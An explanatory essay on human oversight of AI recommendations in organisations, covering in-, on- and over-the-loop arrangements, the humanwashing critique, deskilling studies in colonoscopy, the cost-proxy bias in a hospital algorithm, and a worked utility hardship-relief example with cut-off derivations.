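# Human Oversight of AI Recommendations in Organisations: Values, Empathy and Accountability

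## What "human in the loop" means

"Human in the loop" is the common name for requiring a person to act before an AI system's recommendation takes effect. Employers use the phrase for software that ranks job applicants, banks for credit scores, hospitals for tools that read scans, and utilities and public agencies for systems that sort requests for help. The person is meant to make the decision, but what they actually do ranges from rebuilding the case from the original documents to clicking a button a few hundred times a day.

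### How a recommendation becomes a decision

Before any individual case arises, a provider (the organisation that supplies the AI system) builds a model, usually from past records. A deployer (the organisation that uses the system in its own work) connects it to its files and chooses settings, such as the score below which an applicant fails. For each new case, the system produces a recommendation in the form of a score, a ranking, a summary or a suggested answer. A reviewer is the person whose job is to check the recommendation and accept, change or reject it. Changing or rejecting it is called an override. The organisation then acts on the decision, for example by paying out a loan or sending a letter of refusal.

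Much of the choosing is over before the reviewer looks. Tony Bader, co-founder of Innovative Solutions, describes this problem in the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026). A recruiter receives a shortlist, a credit officer a risk score, and a procurement director a ranked list of suppliers. All three sign off the final choice, but by then the system has sorted the options, left out some of the evidence and presented one answer as the default. The signature shows who was accountable but not who shaped the choice. Bader's article is an argument, not a study, but a simple example illustrates the mechanism. If 300 people apply for a job and the software shows the recruiter 20, the recruiter makes a real choice among those 20, but no person has made any choice about the other 280.

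### In, on and over the loop

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, offer the clearest test for sorting these arrangements, which is roughly to ask what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the output doesn't take effect. With a human on the loop, it takes effect unless the person stops or changes it. Engineers have long ranked automation on a scale, and two neighbouring levels sound almost alike. At one, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at the next, it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. Baum and Laux think these levels differ in kind, which the scale hides. If the reviewer is off sick, no decisions go ahead under the approval rule, but they all do under the veto rule.

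A bank has a human in the loop if a credit officer must sign every loan offer before it goes out. A firm has a human on the loop if its expenses system pays every claim at midnight unless a finance clerk watching the queue holds it back. A human over the loop sets the system's aims and limits beforehand and reviews its aggregate results, but does not handle individual cases. For example, a head of recruitment might decide what the screening software may take into account, then read the quarterly figures on who got interviews.

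Sources use these terms differently. In its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats "over the loop" and "on the loop" as one term for a monitoring role with the ability to take control, as when a driver changes a satellite-navigation route midway. DPEX Network's *Part I: 'Human-in-the-Loop' Is Not a Magic Wand* reserves "over" for governance of the whole system. Baum and Laux count periodic review and limits set in advance as two further kinds of "on the loop". Keeping "over the loop" as a separate term is still useful, because the finance clerk can stop a payment tonight, while the head of recruitment can only change what happens to later applicants.

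The label also depends on what counts as the process. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), in which a US Army lawyer argues for dropping the phrase from military policy, uses adaptive cruise control as an example. The driver is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is only keeping a set speed and distance from the car ahead. Similarly, the recruiter with the shortlist is in the loop for 20 applicants and out of it for 280.

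Almost all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is today's default, and many expected a move to the less strict arrangement of humans on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted the company to start with people in the loop and take them out step by step as confidence in the system grows.

### From missiles to loan files

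The phrase "human in the loop" is decades older than office AI. In *Human Where?*, Anderson and Fort (2022) trace the earliest clear printed use they found to a 1958 report from the US Naval Research Laboratory, though they suspect that engineers were already saying it in the 1940s. Those engineers worked on problems such as aiming missiles, and their loop was a control loop, in which a sensor measures the error, a controller works out a correction, a motor applies it, and the sensor measures again. A human operator could perform one of these steps, but people adapt, which made them hard to describe with a fixed equation. Two of the engineers, Birmingham and Taylor, wrote in 1954 that the behaviour required of the operator should where practicable be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier". The original human in the loop was a component of the control system, and watching over the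 machine for safety was a separate job.

As computers took over the fine corrections, operators began supervising the computers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, set out the general idea of supervisory control, in which one or more people set the starting conditions for a computer, adjust it now and then and receive information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through sensors and machinery in the outside world. The name comes from the office, where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff turn them into detailed actions and report back in summary.

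Sheridan and Hennessy divide the supervisor's work into five steps: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening, and learning from the experience. Feedback runs between the steps at different speeds. Small adjustments happen within the monitoring step almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions somewhat later, and learning changes the plans at long intervals. Their simplest case is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming, presses "door open", and sees the door move. Programmers can supervise current AI coding agents in a similar way, by giving an instruction, looking at what the agent wrote, and instructing it again. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) takes Sheridan's cycle as its starting point because of this similarity.

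Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humanwashing* that a control loop is a loop because it has a return path. Information comes in from sensors, and instructions go back out to the machinery those sensors monitor. Most office decisions about people lack this structure. A lending system takes in an application form, a credit history and bank records, and a decision goes out to the applicant. Nothing routinely goes back to those sources or to the model. When a lender refuses someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have repaid. If a reviewer overrides the recommendation, the correction may stay in the case file and leave the model unchanged, so it could repeat the mistake on the next similar application.

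Wilson and colleagues also distinguish two everyday senses of being "in the loop". Keeping a colleague in the loop about a project means sending them information, normally without expecting them to do anything. Being in a control loop means that one's actions change what happens. An organisation can satisfy the weaker sense by copying someone into the results.

They allow an exception for interactive machine learning, in which people's feedback is used to train the system, but add that this loop is meant to improve the model, not to oversee it. Other researchers want to repair the metaphor rather than abandon it. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) keeps the loop as its basic model and objects only to treating the human as a static checkpoint within it. The two positions are closer than they look because, although most office systems come without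 a return path, a deployer can build one by recording overrides and outcomes and giving them to somebody with the power to change the system. Putting a reviewer at the end of the process does not create that path on its own.

### The humanwashing criticism

Technology leaders tend to use the phrase "human in the loop" when the public worries about AI making mistakes or taking jobs. Axios observed in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) that they promise there will always be humans in the loop, though it remains unsettled who these humans are, what the loop is and where people fit into it. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing. Writers and vendors use the language of human involvement to present a system as favourably as possible without disclosing its drawbacks. Wilson and colleagues quote a typical definition, which says the approach keeps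 human input in the decision process "at some level", and call it so vague that it is practically meaningless.

Anderson and Fort found that by the early 1990s authors were already using "human in the loop" to mean training an algorithm, taking part in a simulation or being involved with a computer system in any way. In 2019 a European Commission expert group defined it as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle of a system. DiNapoli objects that none of these meanings sets a threshold for how involved the person must be. A person who studies each file for an hour and one who approves each file in two seconds both count as in the loop.

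Wilson and colleagues think organisations also have a motive to be vague, because some European legal protections apply only to decisions made "solely" by automated means, and pointing to a human can take a system outside them. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how many organisations behave this way. They propose surveys and workplace observation to find out what people "in the loop" actually do, including how often they override the system. Until somebody does that research, the criticism shows that the phrase can describe a system with almost no oversight, but not how common such systems are.

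The phrase "human in the loop" can have a definite meaning. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* says that a responsible person must confirm that the facts in an output are right and that it suits its purpose, and must be prepared to vouch for it. It also calls for clear requirements on what needs review, who may do it and who gives final approval. An outsider can check whether an agency followed such a rule, but that doesn't establish whether the named person notices errors. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking directly what effect the human has on the decisions and what evidence there is for it.

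### Oversight as a way of reducing harm

Legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price had already argued that policymakers should regulate the whole human-in-the-loop system instead of carelessly placing a human in it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework by twenty researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields, describes in more detail what such a system contains. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the AI system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

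That last part matters most for organisations, because it means that a record of approvals is not evidence of effective oversight in this sense, even if a named employee signed every decision. Baum and Laux, who both helped write the framework, make the same distinction in their own paper. They argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, is in the loop but is not an overseer.

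Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report about a particular patient. Systemic oversight involves reviewing many cases and changing the system or the work around it. For example, a designer might notice that a model's accuracy is drifting and retrain it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's example, a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining. People in every layer monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and they pass problems they cannot fix to another layer. A radiologist can override one bad report but probably can't retrain the model, so someone who can must learn of the pattern. In this framework, people provide the return path that Wilson and colleagues find missing.

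The framework also distinguishes three levels of success, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection means a person spots inadequate output and decides whether to override it. Synergy means people correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that person and AI together do better than either would alone.

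Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people think, but it does not yet show that organisations using it cause less harm.

### An invented case: hardship relief at a utility

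Real tasks rarely fit neatly into the popular division of work in which people supply values and empathy and machines supply memory and scale.

A hypothetical utility company offers relief to households struggling with their bills. It receives 10,000 applications a month, of which 6,000 qualify. An AI system reads each application and recommends whether to grant or refuse it, and the company has told its customers that a human stays in the loop.

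| AI recommendation | Qualifies | Does not qualify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | 5,400 | 400 | 5,800 |
| Refuse | 600 | 3,600 | 4,200 |
| Total | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 |

The AI is right nine times in ten, but its refusals are less reliable. Of its 4,200 refusals, 600 (one in seven) are wrong, compared with about one in fifteen of its grants. These figures are meaningful only if every application has a right answer under the company's rules, which requires somebody to have already decided what counts as hardship.

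Six reviewers have 720 working hours a month between them. If the promise to customers means that a person acts on every application, the reviewers can spend a little over four minutes on each, with no time left for training, meetings or a phone call to the household.

Handover here would mean that a reviewer takes the applications the AI cannot process, such as one that rests on an illegible letter. Error detection would mean finding some of the 600 households that the AI would wrongly turn away and some of the 400 it would wrongly pay. Synergy is harder because the total number of errors has to fall below both the AI's 1,000 and the number that the six reviewers would make without the AI, which the company cannot know until it measures it. Suppose the reviewers correct 500 of the AI's errors but also change 600 recommendations that were right. The company then makes 1,100 wrong decisions,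 more than if it had followed the AI. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice despite contrary evidence, causes the opposite problem, because reviewers leave most of the AI's 1,000 errors uncorrected.

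## Why work does not divide into human values and machine memory and scale

Management writers often assign values and empathy to people, and memory and scale to machines. *Decision-Making Beyond AI*, a typical example from UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School written for executives, says that technology "can provide data at scale, but it cannot interpret values, deliver empathy" or reason about ethics. It therefore advises managers to hand repetitive, data-heavy tasks to AI and remain accountable for the decisions that shape the organisation.

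### The case for the formula

People and machines do have different abilities. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) notes that human working memory holds about four items at once and that attention declines with fatigue, interruptions and heavy caseloads. Software doesn't tire, but a hardship reviewer at the utility has to get through roughly 80 applications a day and probably reads the last one less well than the first.

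Specialisation can also improve results. An essay in Quality Digest recommends it wherever people or algorithms have a clear advantage at part of a task, and assigns sales calls to people and numerical comparisons of companies' finances to algorithms. The gains can be large. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 participants. Reading with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard double reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Cancers found between screening rounds were no more common in the AI group.

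Finally, an organisation can hold a person responsible. A reviewer can explain a refusal to the household and face consequences for a careless one. Adam Mersereau, a professor at UNC Kenan-Flagler, wants people in the process partly for this reason and partly to handle special cases and set limits on what the AI may do.

These are good reasons for giving people and machines different work. It is much less clear that memory and scale should be left to machines, or that the human part of the work stays the same once machines do the rest.

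### Fitts's list and the substitution objection

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts edited a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed eleven things that either people or machines did better. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, reasoning from particular cases to general conclusions, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly, applying force precisely, repeating routine tasks, calculating, and doing many things at once. Engineers later nicknamed such lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts.

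Fitts and his co-authors credited machines with storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, and people with storing large amounts for long periods and recalling the relevant fact at the right time. The kind of memory they credited to people is close to what today's formula assigns to the machine.

Fitts and his colleagues expected their 1951 list to go out of date. They were comparing people with "present-day machines", a phrase quoted in *Reflections On The 1951 Fitts List*, and they warned that nobody could foresee what machines might later do. Some advantages now shift between people and machines very quickly. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. On a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best AI model 39%, but the leading models overtook the experts within about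 a year.

Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Lists that divide work between humans and machines assume substitution, meaning that a machine can take over one function and leave the rest of the work unchanged, and updating a list does not remove that assumption. Dekker and Woods would rather ask how to make people and automation "get along together" than who does what.

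Before the hardship team used AI, for example, a reviewer would open the documents, find a hospital letter between two payslips, and form a view while reading. Now the reviewer opens a file marked "refuse: income above threshold" and has to decide whether that conclusion is wrong. This is different work, because it requires knowing where the AI tends to fail, which nobody at the company needed to know before, and looking for evidence against an answer that is already on the screen.

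The work of checking a computer can cancel the benefit of its help. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made the whole system perform worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

Designers still have to decide which functions to automate, and asking "how do we make them get along?" doesn't settle that. This is probably why Fitts's list, despite decades of criticism, was still the most widely used method of its kind in the late 1990s. The objection is best read as a correction to how designers use such lists. When they compare two ways of splitting a job, they have to count the new work each split creates.

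### What "memory" includes

Machines are plainly better than people at keeping records. The utility's database can hold every application the company has received, more than any employee could remember. Software has also become good at finding the relevant record, which is a separate ability. A language model can connect "no working boiler" with a letter in which somebody wrote that the heating had packed up, but only if somebody filed the letter.

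Using precedent takes more than retrieval. A precedent is a past case that ought to guide a new one, and similar cases don't always qualify. Suppose that last winter the company granted relief to a self-employed plumber after one bad month, and a self-employed caterer now applies with almost identical figures. Whether the plumber's case should guide the decision depends on why the company granted relief. It may have decided that one bad month is enough for anybody, or it may have said yes because the plumber was in hospital. If the file contains only the word "granted", the software can find the case but not the reason for the decision.

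The reasons for rules get lost in the same way. The company might refuse relief on any account less than three months old because a manager once wanted to stop people opening accounts just to claim. A reviewer who remembers this can see that nobody was thinking of a woman who opened her account last month after leaving a violent partner. An AI system could use the reason too if the manager had written it down, but people often don't write down what everyone in the room at the time already knows.

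Some knowledge is hard to write down. Bainbridge describes how operators in industrial plants carry a running picture of the process in their heads, made up of the results of their own predictions and decisions rather than raw readings. This picture takes time to build, so operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An experienced hardship reviewer may have a similar picture. She may know that a local factory has cut its shifts, that one advice charity checks its letters carefully, and that a question on the January form confused people. None of this is in the application on her screen. She might also remember one spectacular fraud too vividly and suspect honest people because of it. When she leaves, the company loses most of what she knows.

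An AI model's memory works differently from a person's. Training leaves traces of an enormous number of records in the model, but those traces stay fixed in ordinary use. Margondai and colleagues note that deployed models lack human-like continual learning. Training a model further on new material can also damage what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Deployers can partly work around these limits by keeping notes or past cases in a separate store, searching it for each new case and adding what they find to the model's input. The model then has access to an earlier case only if somebody stored it and the search finds it. Without such a store or retraining, a reviewer's override does not affect the next recommendation, whereas a human colleague would probably need to be told only once.

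Records also contain old judgements. If the utility trained its model on past decisions, a column headed "qualified" means only that an earlier reviewer said yes. If those reviewers distrusted applicants who had moved house often, the model can learn that pattern and apply it to thousands of people the reviewers never met. Sánchez lists a closely related fault, proxy-label misspecification, among the characteristic errors of decision-support software. It means training a model to predict a stand-in for what one wants to know. A model trained this way has values built into it before any reviewer opens a file, so the formula's split between human values and machine memory does not hold.

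### What "scale" repeats

Organisations scaled human judgement long before they had AI, using written rules, forms, training and supervisors. When a manager at the utility decides that disability benefits should not count as income and trains six reviewers to follow that rule, the reviewers apply one person's judgement to 10,000 applications a month.

Judgement spread in this way is uneven, because six people will read the same rule slightly differently. Software can remove much of that variation. According to Sánchez, decision-support software gives the same numerical output whenever the input is the same, so two households with identical files get the same recommendation at any time of day. This is a gain in fairness, as defenders of the formula rightly claim.

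A consistent system also makes its mistakes consistently. Suppose 150 qualifying applicants a month work irregular shifts, and their most recent payslip shows an unusually good month. If one of the six reviewers mistakes that payslip for normal income, and the company shares the applications out evenly, that reviewer wrongly refuses 25 people. The other 125 get the right answer, and somebody may notice that colleagues are treating the same situation differently. If the AI makes this mistake, it recommends refusing all 150, and nothing in the files looks inconsistent. UNC Kenan-Flagler's article acknowledges that without guardrails, automation can turn small errors into systemic ones.

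Such errors can go unnoticed in practice. Sánchez reports an independent check of a model that hospitals were already using to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The model scored 0.63 on a standard measure of how well a model tells cases apart. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it would rank the patient with sepsis as higher-risk 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Staff can recognise an output that plainly contradicts the patient in front of them, but routine use had not revealed that this model's risk estimates were unreliable across patients as a group.

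Uniform errors are, however, easier to correct. Once the utility discovers the payslip problem, it can correct the recommendations for all 150 applicants with a single change, whereas correcting the habits of several reviewers means persuading each of them. An undiscovered error does more harm at scale, so looking for errors is also more worthwhile.

When several organisations use the same model, they can all wrongly refuse the same people. The utility's AI recommends refusing 600 of the 6,000 households that qualify each month, or one in ten. Suppose the same households also apply to a water company and a local council, whose AIs also wrongly recommend refusing one in ten, and that reviewers at all three follow the recommendations. If the three systems make their errors independently, the chance that all three organisations refuse a given household is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand,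 which is about six households a month. If all three run the same model on the same information with the same settings, they refuse the same 600 households, who then get no help from any of them.

Each organisation has the same error rate in both situations, so none of them could detect the problem from its own figures. Real cases should fall between six and 600. Firms that share a model may choose different cut-offs or feed it different records, and human assessors at separate organisations can share prejudices too. Still, an applicant who tries a second organisation may now get the same judgement again, instead of the separate opinion they would once have got.

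Shared errors also weaken review within one organisation, because a second opinion helps most when the second reader makes different mistakes. Margondai and colleagues cite an experiment in which giving radiologists an AI's predictions did not improve their average performance, partly because they treated the AI's reading as independent of their own. A misleading shadow on a scan can fool both the radiologist and the AI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if their readings were fully independent.

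### Losing the practice needed to step in

A division of work that suits today's staff can also leave them less able to do their part later. Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial plants where designers had automated normal running and kept an operator to take over when something went wrong. Skills deteriorate without use, so an operator who used to run the plant by hand and now only monitors it may handle the controls like a beginner. Yet the operator has to take over when the process is already going wrong and needs unusual actions, which takes more skill than normal running.

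Knowledge also depends on practice. People recall most efficiently what they use often, and Bainbridge argues that they learn how a process behaves only by acting on it and seeing the results. In 1983 there was already concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training. Operators could practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short time in each shift or by using a simulator, although a simulator can't reproduce unforeseen faults.

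The hardship team could face this within a few years. Its present reviewers learned the job by assessing applications from scratch, but a reviewer who joined after the AI was introduced may never have seen an application without a recommendation attached. When the system goes down, that reviewer will have to assess applications from the documents alone.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI software can mark suspicious growths on the screen during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. After that, the date of the examination determined whether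 the AI was on. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before they started using the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked without it, the figure was 145 of 648 (22.4%). The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less focused and less motivated when they search without them.

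There are good reasons for caution. This was an observational comparison of two periods, and the second was unusual. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not account for. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. Advanced adenomas, which matter more for cancer risk, barely changed, from 0.062 to 0.063 per examination. Margondai and colleagues report that critics found this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

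With the AI switched on, the adenoma detection rate was 25.3%, which is also below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before they had any AI. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, but Budzyń and colleagues favour the explanation that exposure to AI had lowered the doctors' unaided performance. If so, randomised trials that compare AI with no AI may exaggerate its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison group have been exposed to it too.

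In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) preferred the term "skill reallocation". They argued that when a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and attend more to other parts. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for rigorous trials.

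Two other studies did not find a decline. In one, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura and colleagues (2025) followed a single centre for three years with AI in half of its examination rooms, and analysed 4,712 matched patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. The research team included developers of the AI system, as the journal's editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, points out.

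*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 31.9% of examinations before the AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. The first and last figures were not significantly different after adjustment for patient differences. For the six experienced doctors, the figures were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%, with no significant change. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and all seven were still gaining experience, which could hide a loss of skill.

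Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because they measured performance after the AI was no longer in use, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. This is only partly reassuring for an organisation that relies on people to take over, because its reviewers will have to step in when the AI fails during normal use, which is closer to the Polish situation. Okumura and colleagues also studied doctors at a centre where AI was in regular use, and saw no decline. The two studies most relevant to handover therefore had different results, and neither randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI.

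Evidence from other technologies is also inconclusive. Margondai and colleagues cite pooled results from dozens of classroom studies in which using calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also report that automation has left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Reviewing AI recommendations is much more like diagnosing a failure than flying a plane by hand.

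Since the risk is uncertain and practice takes fairly little time, it makes sense to schedule some. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular periods with the AI switched off, and measuring separately how well people perform with and without it. At the utility, each reviewer could assess 20 applications a month from the documents alone. At 15 minutes each, that would take the team 30 of its 720 hours. Carefully checking those decisions would also show how many errors the reviewers make without the AI, which the company still needs to know to judge synergy.

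### Testing the division task by task

Dividing a job into subtasks can work very well, as the breast-screening trial showed, but you can't tell from the labels "values" and "scale" where it will. Sánchez found only one randomised trial of AI in open-ended diagnosis, where doctors work out what is wrong from a patient's history and symptoms. Doctors with access to GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The model did best alone, on a task that looks like the human judgement the formula reserves for people. The trial used written cases, so it doesn't establish that the model could replace a doctor at the bedside, but it does suggest that whoever divides the work should measure how well people and AI do each task, and measure again when the model changes.

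Measuring each subtask separately is not enough, because of the effect that Dekker and Woods describe. Suppose the utility has the AI copy income figures from payslips. Reviewers miscopy 4% of the figures and the AI only 2%, so over 10,000 applications a month the change prevents 200 copying errors. If one in five of those errors would have led to a wrong decision, the utility makes 40 fewer wrong decisions a month. But reviewers used to leaf through all the documents to find the payslip, and they noticed things like the hospital letter along the way. Now they don't, and they miss 100 letters a month that would have changed the outcome. The utility ends up with 60 more wrong decisions a month, even though the AI copies the figures more accurately. To find this out, it would have to run both arrangements and compare the final decisions.

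## Settling value judgements before the system is used

Counting wrong decisions, as in the payslip example, treats each one as equally bad. Leaving one household without help in January and giving another £200 it had no claim to are both errors, but few people would call them equally bad. Defining hardship and weighing these errors against each other require value judgements, which are choices about what matters and how much. Data alone cannot settle these choices, and an organisation makes most of them before a reviewer sees the first case.

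At the utility, somebody has to choose the outcome the model will predict, which could be "cannot afford to heat the home this winter" or merely "an earlier reviewer said yes". Somebody also has to choose the input data, the probability above which the system recommends a grant, the exceptions reviewers may make, and what happens by default when a document is missing or nobody acts. Often a developer at the provider makes these choices, and may not think of them as setting policy.

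### Choosing the outcome

A well-documented example of a badly chosen outcome comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined software that picked patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex illnesses more appointments and extra attention from nurses. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people in the United States each year.

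The developers needed a measure of who needs extra care that a computer could learn to predict from past records, and they chose the patient's total medical costs in the following year. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, because they had poorer access to treatment and less reason to trust it. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same predicted cost. At the score that triggered automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

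To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Predicting cost was a defensible choice, because sicker patients tend to cost more, the programme was partly meant to save money, and most of the industry predicted costs too. Accuracy could not have settled which outcome to predict. The researchers trained three new models on the same records, one each to predict total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and flare-ups of chronic conditions. Each model predicted the other two outcomes reasonably well, but Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the total-cost model and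 26.7% under the chronic-condition model. The total-cost model was better at finding expensive patients, since its highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all spending, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-condition model. Whether that is an advantage depends on the programme's purpose, which the hospital has to decide.

The timing of the question also matters. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that a conventional validity check would have passed cost as reliable and well measured, and that an ethical review can miss such a mismatch if it begins only after the model exists. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* asks at the design stage whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. In this case the correction came late but worked fairly well. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails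 to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a new outcome that combined predicted cost with predicted illness. On one measure, this cut the bias by 86%.

The utility could easily make the same mistake by using unpaid bills as a stand-in for hardship, since it already has them on file. Some of the poorest customers pay every bill on time by leaving the heating off. A model that predicts arrears would give them a low score, and it would still look accurate in every test against the company's records.

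### Data, fairness, exceptions and defaults

The choice of data can introduce the same distortion even when the outcome is sound. The bias checklist describes a model of stroke risk in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, though none of them has much to do with strokes. They identify people who see doctors often, so the model may work less well for people who don't.

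Removing sensitive information doesn't necessarily make a system fair. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) calls this approach "fairness through unawareness". A parole model might leave out ethnicity but keep the number of previous offences, which can reflect biased policing. The paper also describes other definitions of fairness, which are each reasonable but can conflict. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in each group, while equality of opportunity, as the paper defines it, requires the same rate among those in each group who deserve a favourable decision.

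Suppose 2,000 of the utility's 10,000 monthly applicants are disabled. Of these, 1,600 qualify for relief, as do 4,400 of the other 8,000. If the AI correctly recommends relief for 90% of qualifying households in both groups, it satisfies equality of opportunity. Demographic parity would instead require granting relief to the same share of each group. At the present overall rate of 58%, only 1,160 disabled applicants would receive it, so at least 440 who qualify would get nothing. Most people would choose equality of opportunity here. The choice is harder in hiring, where being "qualified" may depend on who got earlier chances. A data scientist can calculate both measures, but the calculations don't settle which one the company should use.

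Exceptions and defaults are less technical and easier to overlook. The rule against relief for new accounts needs an exception for somebody who has just left a violent partner, and the company must decide whether a reviewer may make it alone. It must also decide whether an application with a missing payslip leads to a refusal, a reminder or temporary relief. In the hospital programme, two risk thresholds determined how much human attention each patient's case received. The system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. Patients between the 55th and 97th got in only if a doctor acted, and the system didn't prompt anyone to consider those below the 55th.

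### Deriving the cut-off

Suppose the utility's model gives each household a probability *p* that it qualifies. Let C_grant be the cost of a wrong grant and C_refuse the cost of a wrong refusal, and let right decisions cost nothing. If the company grants relief, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_grant. If it refuses, the expected cost is *p* × C_refuse. Granting has the lower expected cost when

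(1 − *p*) × C_grant < *p* × C_refuse.

Adding *p* × C_grant to both sides gives C_grant < *p* × (C_grant + C_refuse), so the company should grant relief when

*p* > C_grant / (C_grant + C_refuse).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cut-off is 1/2. If a wrong refusal is three times as bad as a wrong grant, the cut-off is 1/(1 + 3), or 1/4. A household with a 40% chance of qualifying gets relief in the second case but not in the first.

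Research can inform the ratio but cannot settle it. The company can work out exactly what a wrong grant costs, and it could follow up refused households to learn how many went into debt or stopped heating their homes. But follow-up cannot show how many wasted pounds are as bad as one family spending February in the cold. The company also has to decide whose losses count. If it counts only its own money, a wrong refusal costs it nothing, so C_refuse is zero, the cut-off is 1, and it grants relief only when it is certain. No relief scheme could work like that, so every working scheme already contains some judgement about what a household's suffering is worth, even if nobody has written it down.

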